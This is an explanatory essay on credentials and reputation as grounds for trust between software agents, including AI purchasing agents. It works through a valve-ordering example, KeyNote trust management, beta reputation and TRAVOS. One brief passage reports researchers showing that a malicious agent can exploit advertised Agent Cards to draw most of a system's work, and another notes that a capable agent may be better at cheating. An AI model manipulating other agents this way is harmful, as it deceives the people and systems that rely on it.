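# Credentials and reputation as grounds for trust between agents

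## What it means to trust an unknown agent

Credentials and reputation are two kinds of evidence for deciding whether to deal with a stranger. A credential is a signed statement about the stranger by someone else, and a reputation is an estimate of the stranger's conduct based on past dealings. Merchants relied on both long before computers, through letters of introduction and talk at trade fairs. Computer scientists began studying them in the 1990s, as the internet brought together people who had never met. They now also matter for AI programs that buy, sell and negotiate on someone's behalf.

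Suppose a pump manufacturer uses a purchasing agent, a program that finds parts, negotiates terms and places orders. The agent needs a batch of valves worth $12,000 to the company. Two supplier agents offer the batch for $10,000, paid in advance, and the buyer has never dealt with either. One has a certificate from an auditing firm stating that it acts for a registered manufacturer, may sign contracts of up to $20,000, and passed the firm's audit last spring, but it has no history of deals. The other has no certificate, but customers have rated 50 of its completed deals, 48 of them favorably. Which supplier should the purchasing agent choose, if either?

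An *agent* is a program that acts for someone and decides for itself how to deal with other parties. Its *principal* is the person or organization that it acts for and that answers for it. The purchasing agent's principal is the pump company. The *relying party* is the agent that must decide whether to trust a counterpart, in this case the purchasing agent. The auditing firm is the *issuer* of the *credential*, which is, strictly, a signed statement about the holder of a cryptographic key. The supplier agent signs its messages with the secret half of the key, which only it holds, and anyone with the public half can check that a message comes from the agent the auditor vouched for.

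A *policy* is the relying party's set of rules about which credentials suffice for which action, for instance "order up to $20,000 from any supplier that one of these three auditors has certified". *Trust Management*, a survey chapter by Ardagna, Damiani and colleagues, distinguishes policies from credentials by whether they are signed. A policy is an unsigned statement that the local system trusts unconditionally, while a credential comes from another party, and the system has to verify its signature before using it. The chapter also describes a third category, declarations, which a party makes about itself without any authority's signature. For example, a certified supplier's claim that it always ships within a week is a declaration, which the auditor's signature does not cover.

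*Reputation* is an estimate of an agent's conduct based on its past dealings, including those that others report. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, distinguishes it from trust by noting that a person can sensibly trust someone "despite [their] bad reputation". The person may have private knowledge, say from years of direct dealings, that outweighs what everybody else reports. The purchasing agent has no such knowledge of either supplier, so its decision depends heavily on other people's reports.

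### Authority, competence and conduct

The question of whether the buyer can trust a supplier combines three others. Does the supplier's agent have the authority to make this deal? Are the agent and the firm behind it competent to carry out the deal? And will the agent behave well next time, when it might gain by behaving badly?

The certificate is good evidence of the agent's authority. If the auditor checked the manufacturer's papers and nobody has stolen the key, the agent is authorized to commit its principal to a $10,000 contract. The ratings are much weaker evidence of authority, since the agent could have satisfied 48 customers without ever being allowed to sign for more than $5,000. *Decentralized Trust Management* (Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy, 1996) illustrates the question of authority with a bank. The bank requires at least *k* officers to approve any loan of $1,000,000 or less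 (a policy), an employee proves that he counts as one of the *k* (a credential), and the bank specifies who may issue such proofs (a trust relationship). This arrangement does not check whether the officer is honest or a good judge of loans.

Both suppliers offer some evidence of competence, but it is limited. The audit covers only what the auditor examined last spring, and the ratings cover only what customers ordered. Jøsang calls the purpose for which one party trusts another the *scope* of the trust. In his example, Alice trusts Bob as a babysitter and Bob trusts Eric as a mechanic, but it does not follow that Alice should trust Eric with her child or her car. Similarly, fifty good deals in garden hoses are weak evidence that a supplier can be trusted for industrial valves.

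An agent's conduct is harder to predict than its competence. An incompetent supplier tends to fail whatever the size of the order, but a dishonest one may deliver perfectly on 50 small orders and keep the money on the first large one. Many definitions of trust do not separate the two cases. Jøsang starts from the sociologist Diego Gambetta's 1988 definition, in which trust is the subjective probability with which one individual expects another to perform an action on which the first one's welfare depends. Inability and bad faith both lower that probability. A buyer placing a single order may not care which of them it is facing, but the difference matters a good deal when forecasting a supplier's behaviour, because temptation can lead a supplier to act in bad faith but mostly doesn't affect its skill.

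The buyer needs more than a correct probability to decide what to do. Jøsang distinguishes *reliability trust*, the estimate that the other party will perform, from *decision trust*, the willingness to depend on that party in a given situation. In his example, people at a fire drill refuse to climb down from a third-floor window on a worn rope, but they use the same rope when the building is really burning. They still consider the rope just as unreliable, but staying inside has become more dangerous.

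The valves allow the same point in numbers. Suppose that the buyer takes the rated supplier's record at face value and puts the chance of delivery at 48 in 50, or 0.96. Delivery gains the company $2,000 (valves worth $12,000 for a price of $10,000), and non-delivery loses it the $10,000. With *p* for the chance of delivery, the order is worth placing if

*p* × 2,000 > (1 − *p*) × 10,000,

that is, if *p* is above about 0.83. At 0.96 the expected gain is 1,920 − 400 = $1,520, and the buyer should order. Now suppose that missing valves would also stop the assembly line, at a cost of $90,000. The loss from a failure rises to $100,000, the threshold rises to about 0.98, and the same order from the same supplier has an expected value of 1,920 − 4,000 = −$2,080. Some would refuse even where the sum comes out positive. Falcone and Castelfranchi, whom Jøsang quotes, hold that the possible damage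 can be so great that an agent finds the risk intolerable, however small the probability and however large the payoff.

The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1993 that the word "trust" adds nothing to such a calculation. In his view, reliability, utility and risk are enough to describe economic dealings, and trust proper belongs to love and friendship, where people do not keep track of what they gain and lose. Jøsang answers that economic models of risk are abstract and leave out how to build the systems that collect, process and distribute the evidence. The valve example supports both points. The calculation needed only a probability and some payoffs, as Williamson would expect, but it took the 0.96 as given. The difficult part is determining whether 50 ratings, or an auditor's signature, can justify a number like that.

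Part of the difficulty is that either kind of evidence makes the buyer depend on third parties. Jøsang distinguishes *functional trust*, which is trust that someone will do the job, from *referral trust*, which is trust in someone's ability to recommend a person who will. The buyer needs referral trust in the auditor if it relies on the certificate, and in 50 customers it has never met if it relies on the ratings.

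### Hidden quality and hidden actions

Economists distinguish two risks in dealing with strangers, according to what the buyer cannot see. The first, *adverse selection*, is the risk that the parties who come forward are worse than average because their quality is hidden. Suppose that half of all valve suppliers are sound and half are shoddy. A sound batch costs $9,000 to make and is worth $12,000 to the buyer; a shoddy one costs $3,000 and is worth $4,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $8,000. At that price the sound suppliers lose money on every batch, so they leave. A buyer who realizes this will offer no more than $4,000, and only shoddy suppliers will sell, although buyers and sound suppliers would both have gained from trading. George Akerlof described this process in 1970.

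*Moral hazard* is the risk that a party behaves badly after the other side has accepted it, because its actions are hidden or go unpunished. Once it has the $10,000, even a sound supplier may substitute a cheaper alloy, serve a bigger customer first, or ship nothing. Testing the supplier's quality before the deal does not remove this temptation.

Certificates and ratings address these risks differently. A certificate can help against adverse selection if the auditor can tell sound suppliers from shoddy ones and refuses to certify the latter. It does less by itself against moral hazard, because a supplier certified in the spring still decides what to ship in December. Ratings may help with both risks. Past deals are evidence of quality, and the prospect of being rated gives the supplier an incentive to behave well, as Jøsang notes of reputation scores generally. That incentive lasts only as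 long as the supplier wants more customers, so a supplier that plans to close next month has little reason to care about a bad rating.

### Two traditions

Research on credentials and research on reputation began separately, and for a while the researchers meant different things by trust. In 1996, Blaze and colleagues introduced the term "trust management" for writing policies and credentials, checking whether credentials satisfy a policy, and deferring to third parties where local information runs out. The certificates then in use tied a name to a key, so a program could identify who held the key but had to find out separately what that person was allowed to do. Blaze and colleagues wanted a direct answer to the question "can we trust this public key for this purpose?" In their system, a company could authorize a key to sign purchase orders of up to $500 alone, and up to $5,000 if a second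 authorized key countersigned. The policy could leave out the keyholder's name and rank.

This is trust in the sense of authority. Its inventors wrote that when one person signs another's key record, the signature expresses only the belief that the key belongs to the person named, not a judgment of that person's integrity. The same warning applies to the auditor's certificate. A buyer that treats it as a promise of good behavior is assuming something the auditor may never have examined.

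Also in 1996, Lars Rasmusson and Sverker Jansson contrasted "hard" security, meaning mechanisms such as authentication and access control, with "soft" security, meaning social control among the participants. Jøsang, who credits them with the distinction, explains that traditional security protects the owner of a resource against intruders, as defined by the owner's policy. But users also need protection from the people who offer resources, such as a service provider that gives out false information. Such a provider violates a norm that its customers share but nobody has written down as a policy, even though it doesn't break into anything and may not break the law where it is based. Jøsang therefore defines soft security as the collaborative enforcement of, and adherence to, common ethical norms by the members of a community.

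Bonatti, Duma and colleagues (2005), in *An Integration of Reputation-based and Policy-based Trust Management*, called policy-based trust "strong and crisp" and reputation-based trust "soft and social", and traced the contrast to where each had developed. Policy-based trust came out of structured organizations, which have certifying authorities to sign credentials. It applies rules in a formal logic to exact attributes, such as a requester's age or address, and produces a yes or a no. Reputation-based trust came out of open communities such as eBay and peer-to-peer networks, where there might be no such authority but many users were willing to rate one another. It produces a degree of trust on a continuous scale and can give recent reports more weight than old ones. Much of the evidence it uses is unsigned or signed only by whoever made the report.

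Bonatti and colleagues thought the separation owed much to habit, since researchers had picked scenarios that one approach could handle alone, while real situations are often mixed. They proposed a policy language that could use both approaches. They also cited a broader definition of trust management, from a 2003 thesis by Tyrone Grandison, which includes evidence of competence, honesty, security and dependability. Within seven years, the term had spread from the question of authority to all three questions. *Hard trust* means accepting a counterpart because credentials prove that it satisfies the policy, while *soft trust* means accepting it because evidence of past behavior makes good conduct likely enough.

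A market of AI agents is a mixed case of this sort, with registered companies and auditors alongside a crowd of strangers, and it is growing quickly. Osmonbekov reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026) that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Meta's Muse agent within about six weeks of its launch in September 2026. They use it most often for shopping, with an average purchase of over $200, and Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard for how such agents deal with the agents of businesses. OpenAI's rival, Dots, can also make purchases and became available to $20-a-month subscribers in December, according to Forlini in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

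The purchasing agent can handle its valve order in four ways. It can insist on credentials and take the certified supplier, on the ground that authority is the only thing a stranger can prove. It can go by past behavior and take the supplier with 50 rated deals, because a supplier authorized to sign a contract may still break it. It can require both, considering only certified suppliers and then using ratings to choose among them, in which case neither of these two qualifies yet. Or it can limit its potential losses instead of trying to predict what either supplier will do, by ordering ten valves first or having a third party hold the $10,000 until the goods arrive.

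## The case for proving authority with credentials

The case for credentials is that an agent can check now whether someone entitled to authorize a stranger's deal has done so, but cannot observe what the stranger will do later. The relying party decides in advance which proofs it will accept for each action, asks every counterpart for them, and turns away anyone who lacks them, however well recommended. Instead of predicting how the counterpart will behave, it caps the amount at stake and makes sure it knows whom to pursue if the deal goes wrong.

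### One decision, step by step

Suppose the pump company gives its purchasing agent three rules:

- Accept any supplier certified by an auditor whom our trade body accredits, for orders of up to $20,000.
- The certificate must cover the amount of the order and must not have expired.
- Keep a log of every order of $5,000 or more.

The company also stores the trade body's public key, the only outside key it trusts from the start. The certified supplier now offers its valves for $10,000, and the decision is made as follows.

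1. The buyer sends the supplier's agent a random number that it has never used before. The agent replies with its offer, the random number and two credentials: the auditor's certificate for the supplier's key, and the trade body's accreditation of the auditor's key. It signs the whole reply with its secret key.
2. The buyer checks that signature against the public key named in the auditor's certificate. A match shows that the sender holds the secret key, and the random number shows that the reply is not a copy of an old one.
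3. The buyer checks the signatures on the two credentials. If anyone had altered a digit of the $20,000 limit, the auditor's signature would no longer match.
4. The buyer checks that neither credential has expired and that neither issuer has withdrawn its statement.
5. The buyer looks for a chain from its own policy to the supplier's key. The policy names the trade body's key, the accreditation names the auditor's key, and the certificate names the supplier's key. The conditions attached to every link must hold for this order.
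6. The chain exists and $10,000 is within every limit, so the answer is yes. With a link missing, it would be no.

A supplier that has never met the buyer may not know which credentials to send. In the simplest exchange that Ardagna and colleagues describe, the party guarding the resource, here the buyer, answers an incomplete request by sending its policy, and the supplier tries again. This shows the buyer's rules to a stranger and makes the supplier hand over all its relevant credentials at once. In later designs, the two sides can reveal requirements and credentials gradually, and each can demand proofs from the other.

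Blaze, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1999), in *The KeyNote Trust-Management System Version 2*, spelled out how a program can carry out step 5. In KeyNote, policies and credentials take the same form: each states who issues it, which keys it authorizes and on what conditions. The relying party's own rules have a special issuer called POLICY, which may authorize anything. The program returns one of an ordered set of answers, for instance Reject, ApproveAndLog and Approve, from lowest to highest. To find it, the program works out a value *V* for each key *K*:

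*V*(*K*) = max[ *d*(*K*), min(*c*₁, *V*(*K*₁)), min(*c*₂, *V*(*K*₂)), … ]

Here *d*(*K*) is Approve if *K* signed the request and Reject otherwise. Each further term stands for one statement *K* has issued, where *c*₁ is the answer that the statement's conditions allow for this request and *K*₁ is the key the statement authorizes. The relying party acts on *V*(POLICY).

For the valves, the supplier's key signed the request, so its value is Approve. The auditor's certificate allows Approve at a price of $10,000, so the auditor's key also gets Approve, and so does the trade body's. The pump company's own rule allows only ApproveAndLog for an order of this size. The result is the lower of the two values, ApproveAndLog, so the agent places the order and logs it. If the price had been $25,000, the certificate's condition would have failed and the result would have been Reject.

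Under these rules the auditor could also sell the company valves without holding any certificate of its own, because a KeyNote statement that lets a key pass authority on also lets that key use it. The company may not have intended this, and would have to add a condition to prevent it. Blaze and colleagues warned in 1996 that policies written in such a flexible language can have "unfortunate or unexpected consequences".

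### What the proof establishes

A yes means that a named issuer made a statement about a key, and that the relying party's rules accept the statement for this action. Both are nearly certain if the cryptography is sound and the issuers have kept their own keys safe. But neither shows that the valves will arrive. To predict the supplier's conduct from the proof, the buyer needs four further assumptions.

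A valid credential does not prove that the issuer was right. KeyNote makes this the relying party's responsibility: the policy must defer only to parties that deserve trust, and the program cannot check that they do. The problem is slightly worse because KeyNote's formula takes a maximum. If a trade body accredits ten auditors and nine of them turn a supplier down, the tenth auditor's certificate is still enough for approval. Suppose each auditor independently has a 5% chance of mistakenly passing a shoddy supplier. A shoddy supplier that applies to all ten then has a 40% chance of getting at least one certificate (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Requiring two certificates cuts this to about 9%, and KeyNote has an operator for such rules. This helps less if the auditors all read the same misleading paperwork.

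The statement must also still be true. The auditor visited last spring, and the factory, its owners or the software that negotiates for it may have changed since then.

The party using the key also has to be the one the auditor examined. A signature identifies a key, and people can copy, steal or sell keys. With AI agents, it may even be unclear what counts as the same party. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that internet standards groups have often been imprecise about whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it. Her example is an agent that creates a subagent to do part of a task.

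Finally, the attribute the issuer certified has to be relevant to behavior, and registration or authority to sign may not be. Finding out whether certified parties behave better takes evidence about their behavior, which checking a signature can't provide.

If the buyer were 95% sure of each of these four assumptions, and they were independent, it could be only about 81% sure that all four held (0.95⁴). The valve order needed a chance of delivery above 83%. Even a flawless proof can leave this much doubt about the assumptions, although 81% is not an estimate of the chance of delivery, because the supplier might deliver even if an assumption failed.

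### Expiry and revocation

Issuers can limit the damage from outdated statements by putting an end date on them. In KeyNote the end date is another condition, which fails once the date has passed. A statement that stays valid for a long time leaves the buyer relying on old information, but a shorter period makes more work for the issuer.

*Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari et al., 2025) proposes that AI agents' credentials last less than five minutes. An auditor would then have to issue at least 288 a day for each supplier. It would not inspect a valve factory that often, so its server would keep re-signing the findings of the last inspection. Short-lived credentials protect the buyer well against a stolen key or a cancelled authorization, because the auditor can stop signing, but they don't help if the factory has deteriorated without the auditor noticing.

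*Revocation* is the withdrawal of a credential before its end date. It is hard to handle in systems like KeyNote, which are *monotonic*, meaning that adding a credential can never lower the result. In the formula, a new statement adds one more term inside a maximum, and neither a maximum nor a minimum falls when one of its inputs rises. If the auditor signs a statement reading "do not deal with this supplier" and the buyer adds it to the program's other inputs, the answer is still yes.

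KeyNote's designers chose this property for safety. If a network fault or an attacker stops some credentials from arriving, the buyer may refuse a legitimate supplier, but it will never approve one that it would have refused had every credential arrived. The buyer can also let the supplier collect and present its own credentials, because the supplier gains nothing by holding one back.

Ardagna and colleagues contrast KeyNote with REFEREE, a system for web applications that allows statements denying an action and returns true, false or unknown. The drawback of allowing denials is that a supplier could benefit from hiding one from the buyer.

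In 1996 Blaze and colleagues sketched a way to revoke credentials without issuing denials. The issuer writes the credential so that it counts only together with a recent statement from a revocation service, which regularly broadcasts that the key is still good. If that statement is missing, the credential is refused. The buyer can ask for fresher statements when more money is at stake, perhaps a day old for a $500 order and a minute old for $10,000. Li and Feigenbaum, in *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation*, argued that revocation schemes were needlessly costly, complex and confusing partly because their designers had misunderstood how revocation makes conclusions lapse over time.

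### Advantages over asking around

Credentials work at first contact. A certified supplier's proof is just as strong if it has never completed a deal. A market that admitted only agents with a track record would give new agents no way to build one. Apart from any check for revocation, the decision also involves only the buyer and the supplier, so the buyer doesn't have to find and question former customers.

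Requiring credentials also prevents a supplier from gaining trust through the number of its endorsements alone. If ten thousand unknown keys sign statements praising an uncertified supplier, those statements don't count, because no chain from POLICY reaches any of the keys. The buyer does not need to work out whether ten thousand customers or one person with a script produced them. This protection is only as good as the list of trusted issuers, but that list is short enough for a person to read.

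Credentials also limit authority in advance. In one of KeyNote's examples, a chief financial officer lets the vice president and any one of five middle managers jointly approve spending below $7,500, with amounts of $2,500 or more logged. A request for $5,500 signed by the vice president and a manager is approved and logged, while the same request signed by two middle managers is rejected. Another credential lets any one middle manager approve spending below $500 alone. These limits apply to each request separately, so a single manager could approve twenty orders of $499, or $9,980 in all, unless the company's software keeps a running total and includes it in the query. The orders would at least appear in the log, which records any purchase of $100 or more approved this way.

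The same log makes decisions easy to audit. An accountant who reruns the valve decision a year later with the same rules, credentials and request will get the same answer and see which signature it depended on. If the auditor turns out to have been careless, the company can remove the auditor from the policy and list every order that depended on that auditor.

Lastly, a credential can name someone who is responsible for the agent. Flanagan thinks working out liability is perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, goes further in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). He wants every agent to have a verifiable identity and a defined scope of authority, and every action to be traceable to a real person who can withdraw that authority at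 any time. Liability is probably the best link between credentials and conduct, because a supplier that can be traced and sued has something to lose. How much it has to lose depends on whether it is solvent and whether $10,000 is worth suing over.

Naming people reduces their privacy. An agent's requests can reveal what a person wants and under what constraints. In Flanagan's example, someone needs a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If services could link such requests through a shared identifier, they would learn a great deal. But proof of authority does not always require a name. In an example from the 1996 paper, an electronic voting system might require proof that someone is a registered voter while being forbidden to learn who they are. A compromise for commerce might be for the issuer to keep the name and disclose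 it only in a dispute.

### Identity, authority and ability

Credentials for AI agents certify quite different things, so a buyer that sees a valid signature should check what it covers.

Some credentials establish identity. The Agent Name Service, an open specification hosted by an arm of the Linux Foundation and still in draft, links an agent's domain name to certificates and to a public log of registrations. A counterpart can confirm that an agent calling itself payments.example.com belongs to that domain, that its registration is current, and that it holds the right key. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* states, "Applications still decide what a peer may do." Raskar and colleagues note that an ordinary web certificate proves ownership of a domain and nothing about an agent's code or behavior. Identity alone implies almost nothing about conduct, but it matters because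 lawsuits and track records must both be tied to a stable name.

Credentials for delegated authority show what an agent's principal allows it to do. The purchasing limits in KeyNote are one example. Shikiar counts Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as current contributions to standards for agent payments. A buyer can use such a credential to check what the supplier's agent can validly promise. The credential may also be weak evidence of reliability, because a firm with something to lose was willing to be bound by this agent.

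Evidence of tested ability comes closest to predicting how an agent will perform. Many agents now only advertise their skills. Google's Agent Card, for example, is a file in which an agent's operator lists what the agent can do. Security researchers at Trustwave have shown that a malicious agent can exploit such cards to attract most of the work in a system without faking its identity. Raskar and colleagues propose replacing these advertisements with AgentFacts, signed documents in which outside issuers vouch for an agent's capabilities and audits. Whoever relies on the documents chooses which issuers to accept and can require at least two independent audits.

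*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the checks an issuer might run before signing a credential. The issuer confirms who controls the agent. It sends the agent a fresh prompt and checks the answer for a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies the underlying language model. It also tests each tool the agent claims to have and runs standard benchmarks. The paper's sample credential records an overall score of 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a set of tests for AI agents, with scores of 0.82 for planning, 0.75 for using tools in a web shop, 0.68 for operating a computer and 0.89 for lateral thinking.

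If the model and tools stay the same, a buyer can reasonably expect similar performance on similar tasks. But the 0.785 score is an average over four skills, and delivering goods after payment is not one of them. The score concerns the negotiating software, while the valve buyer depends mainly on the factory behind it. Skill is also no evidence of good faith, since a more capable agent may be better at cheating.

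Because credentials are static, Xu and colleagues add live checks at the time of the deal. In one example, the buyer asks the agent to summarize a new text, look up the date and compute a digital fingerprint of the text within a time limit. In another, each side computes a fingerprint of the conversation so far to confirm that neither has lost track of it. On a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, the whole scheme responded within seconds and cost less than a dollar in fees. Xu and colleagues also prove that an attacker has only a negligible chance of passing off a false identity or a false current state to an honest counterpart. The proof assumes that issuers do their job properly. It covers only forgery, so a supplier with a genuine certificate and a working agent would pass every check even if it never intended to ship anything.

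### Identity and intent

That supplier illustrates the standard objection to this approach. Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that the identity layer the web is building for AI agents will show who is requesting access but not whether to grant it.

The objection is plainly right about credentials that prove only identity, and the Agent Name Service paper concedes this. Flanagan agrees that knowing which software made a request tells her remarkably little about whether to allow it. The objection is less fair to credentials that prove authority, because a KeyNote policy does determine whether to allow a request, on terms the resource's owner set beforehand. Even so, an agent that is correctly granted access may then misuse it.

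A defender of credentials can reply that authorization is meant to establish whether an action is permitted, not to predict its outcome. A bank that requires *k* officers to approve a loan is not using that rule to forecast whether the borrower will repay, so a default does not mean the check failed. KeyNote has a similarly limited role. It only advises on whether an action complies with policy, and the application that called it decides what to do. On this view, people who complain that credentials do not reveal intentions want something that a different tool should provide.

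The reply is sound, but it helps the supplier of the valves more than the buyer. The supplier is paid in advance, so it mainly needs to know that the purchasing agent may commit the pump company to $10,000 and that the payment is good. It has little reason to care about the buyer's character. The buyer has to pay before it receives anything. A valid certificate identifies the company that will owe it a batch of valves, but the buyer still has to judge whether that company will send them.

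## The case for judging agents by past behavior

A supplier's record of past deals is direct evidence about whether it will ship the valves, which a certificate leaves open. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, agree that an agent cannot learn from a provider's certificates how reliable the provider is.

Rasmusson and Janson, who drew the contrast between hard and soft security in 1996, worried about what happens when a check fails. Anyone who gets past a hard barrier, such as a password, has access to everything behind it. Social control assumes that some bad actors will get in, so the other participants keep watching, and an actor can continue only as long as it behaves. *Reactive Security and Social Control*, which the two wrote with Andreas Rasmusson, defines hard security as methods that do not reevaluate a privilege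 after granting it. The paper argues that cryptography cannot determine whether a program is hostile. Certifying every program would delay new software and bug fixes, and users would still need a reason to trust the certifier.

The contrast is less sharp today, because an issuer that re-signs a credential every five minutes does reevaluate it, though only on the points it chooses to check. Customers check whether the goods arrived, which the issuer does not.

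### Four ways to pick a seller

In 1996, Rasmusson and Janson described software they were building to study social control in simulated markets. The simulated buyers could pick a seller at random, pick the cheapest, stay with a favorite, or follow a local recommendation.

Suppose half the sellers always ship and the other half never do. A buyer that picks at random each time keeps losing its money on about half its orders. A buyer that picks the cheapest seller probably does worse, because a seller that never ships has no costs and can undercut everyone. A buyer that drops any seller that fails to ship, and stays with the first one that does, loses one payment on average. Twenty such buyers lose about 20 payments in total if they search separately, but only about one if they order in turn and tell one another what happened.

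Huynh and colleagues made a similar comparison using FIRE, their model for combining several kinds of evidence about a provider. Their market had 10 good sellers, 40 ordinary, 45 bad and 5 erratic. A group of 500 buyers used each method of choosing a seller, and each purchase scored between −10 and 10. Buyers who chose at random did worst throughout. Those who used only their own experience needed more than 100 purchases to reach a reasonable score. Buyers who also asked other customers averaged −0.50 on the first purchase and 2.57 on the tenth. When sellers could also provide signed references from earlier customers, the averages were 0.71 and 5.89, even though sellers could choose which references to show.

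All the simulated agents reported honestly, which Huynh and colleagues admit is unrealistic for an open market. When they also tested a market where every seller's performance was random, buyers with a trust model did no better than buyers without one. Records help only if sellers differ and their past conduct predicts how they will act in the next deal.

### From a record to a number

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, showed how to turn a record into a probability. The buyer starts by treating every possible delivery rate *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each good deal makes high rates more plausible, and each bad deal makes low ones more plausible. After *r* good and *s* bad outcomes, the plausibility of a rate *p* is proportional to *p*ʳ(1 − *p*)ˢ. Statisticians call this a beta distribution, and its average is

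(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

The result is the same as if the buyer had added one imaginary good deal and one imaginary bad deal to the record. A supplier with 50 good deals and no bad ones gets 51/52, or about 0.98, and one with no deals gets 1/2.

The rated valve supplier, with 48 good deals and two bad ones, gets 49/52, or 0.94. This is slightly below the 0.96 that the buyer got by dividing good deals by total deals. The expected gain on the $10,000 order falls from $1,520 to about $1,310, so the buyer should still order from this supplier. The certified supplier has no past deals, so it gets 0.5, well below the 0.83 needed to justify the order.

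Customers may be only partly satisfied, so Jøsang and Ismail let them split a rating. A batch that arrives complete but late might count as half a good deal and half a bad one. They also give bigger deals more weight. Suppose a supplier has delivered 50 orders of $100 and failed to deliver one of $10,000. Counting each deal once gives an estimate of 51/53, or 0.96. If every $1,000 counts as one deal, the record becomes 5 good deals and 10 bad ones, and the estimate drops to 6/17, or 0.35. For someone about to pay $10,000, the lower figure is surely the better guide.

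### Adding other people's experience

Most buyers have too few deals with any one supplier to judge it on those alone. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) presents a procedure in which a buyer starts with its own experience and asks witnesses (other agents that have dealt with the supplier) only when that experience is limited.

Suppose the pump company places three small orders with a supplier and all three arrive. The beta estimate is 4/5, or 0.80. The purchasing agent calculates its confidence, meaning the share of the beta distribution within a chosen margin of the estimate. With a margin of 0.1 either way, the confidence is only 42%. If the company wants 95%, the agent asks witnesses for reports. It would not ask if it were already confident enough, because reports take time to collect and may mislead.

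A witness now reports 48 good deals and two bad ones. Adding the counts together gives 51 good and two bad, and an estimate of 0.95. Teacy and colleagues show that this is as good as having seen all 53 deals oneself, provided that the supplier treats both customers alike, the witness tells the truth, and both customers count the same things as success. Any of these conditions may fail. For example, a supplier might take more care over a large customer than a small one, and a witness might lie because it is the supplier's partner or competitor.

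TRAVOS therefore weights each witness by how accurate its earlier reports were. The agent records what the witness told it about each supplier and how its own deal with that supplier then turned out. It sorts the reports into five bands by the delivery rate they implied (0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4, and so on). The new report implies a rate of 0.94, so the agent looks up this witness's earlier reports between 0.8 and 1. It forms a beta distribution from the outcomes of the deals that followed, and the share of the distribution between 0.8 and 1 is the witness's accuracy, *ρ*. A witness with no history gets a *ρ* of 0.2. A witness whose reports in this band were followed by ten good deals and no bad ones gets about 0.91.

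The agent then moves the report toward ignorance. If *E* is the reported estimate, the adjusted one is

0.5 + *ρ*(*E* − 0.5),

and the agent adjusts the spread of the distribution in the same way before converting the result back into a number of deals. The effect is drastic. The 50 deals from the witness with ten good calls behind it count as about 27, and they raise the buyer's estimate from 0.80 to 0.91. The same 50 deals from an unknown witness count as about 1.3. They actually lower the estimate slightly, to 0.78, because the adjustment has pulled a glowing report most of the way down to 0.5.

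Teacy and colleagues tested this on 101 simulated suppliers, with delivery rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 20 witnesses. Lying witnesses inverted the rates they reported, so 0.9 became 0.1. When half the witnesses lied, a buyer with no experience of its own did better using TRAVOS than guessing 0.5 for every supplier, and it improved as it learned which witnesses to believe. A version of the beta system that threw out reports far from the average did not improve, because it kept no record of which witnesses had been right. When all the witnesses lied, both methods did worse than guessing.

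Witnesses can also harm a buyer that has its own experience. When half the witnesses lied and the buyer had dealt with each only ten times before, a buyer that combined their reports with its own experience was for a while less accurate than one that ignored witnesses. This effect disappeared once the buyer had dealt with each witness 20 times. A purchasing agent in a large market may never deal with the same witness that often.

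An agent may perform well at one service and badly at another, so TRAVOS keeps separate records for different obligations. In FIRE, buyers rate separate aspects of each deal, such as quality and honesty. Both practices make the evidence more relevant but leave less of it for each estimate. If a supplier's 50 good deals fall evenly into ten categories, the buyer has only five relevant deals, and the estimate falls from 0.98 to 6/7, or 0.86.

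### Reputation as information

A record of past behavior helps buyers predict what a seller will do and deters the seller from behaving badly. *Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008) connects prediction with the problem of hidden quality, and deterrence with the problem of hidden actions. Real sellers usually present both problems, but a record can address one well and the other badly.

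For prediction, the average estimate can be too reassuring. The buyer may also want to know how high the failure rate of a supplier with a clean record could still be. Surgeons face the same question when a new operation has had no deaths so far. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that if something has not happened in *n* cases, with *n* above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. This is because, if each deal fails with probability *f*, the chance of *n* clean deals in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*fn*), which falls to 5% when *fn* is about 3.

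Fifty clean deals are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%, and 300 clean deals show only that the rate is probably below 1%. For the valve order that could stop the assembly line, the buyer needed a failure rate below about 2%. A supplier with 50 clean deals just qualifies by the average estimate, which puts its success rate at 51/52. A buyer who wanted to rule out a higher failure rate with 95% confidence would need about 150 clean deals. Rare disasters are even harder to rule out. A supplier that stole the payment once in every 1,000 deals would have a 74% chance of completing 300 clean deals.

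The rule also assumes that each deal has the same chance of failing, independent of the others. That may be reasonable for a machine that occasionally makes a faulty valve, but not for a supplier that decides each time whether to cheat. Three hundred clean deals of $100 are weak evidence about whether such a supplier would cheat for $10,000.

### Reputation as a sanction

Such a supplier may nevertheless behave well if cheating would cost it future business. Suppose that it earns a profit of π in every period in which buyers trust it, and that buyers who learn of any cheating never return. Let the *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value to the supplier today of a dollar it will receive next period. It is below 1 because money later is worth less than money now, and because the supplier might go out of business in the meantime. The future profits that the supplier puts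 at risk by cheating are worth

δπ + δ²π + δ³π + … = δπ / (1 − δ).

If *g* is what it gains by cheating once, over and above the profit from an honest deal, it stays honest only if

*g* ≤ δπ / (1 − δ).

If the supplier earns π = 10 per period and its discount factor is δ = 0.95, the limit is 9.5/0.05 = 190. The supplier will not cheat to gain 100, but it will cheat to gain 500. It would need to earn more than 26 per period to turn down the 500.

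Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, reaches an equivalent condition for a seller that must put effort into making a product work. The result also applies when each buyer buys only once, as long as each can see what happened to earlier buyers.

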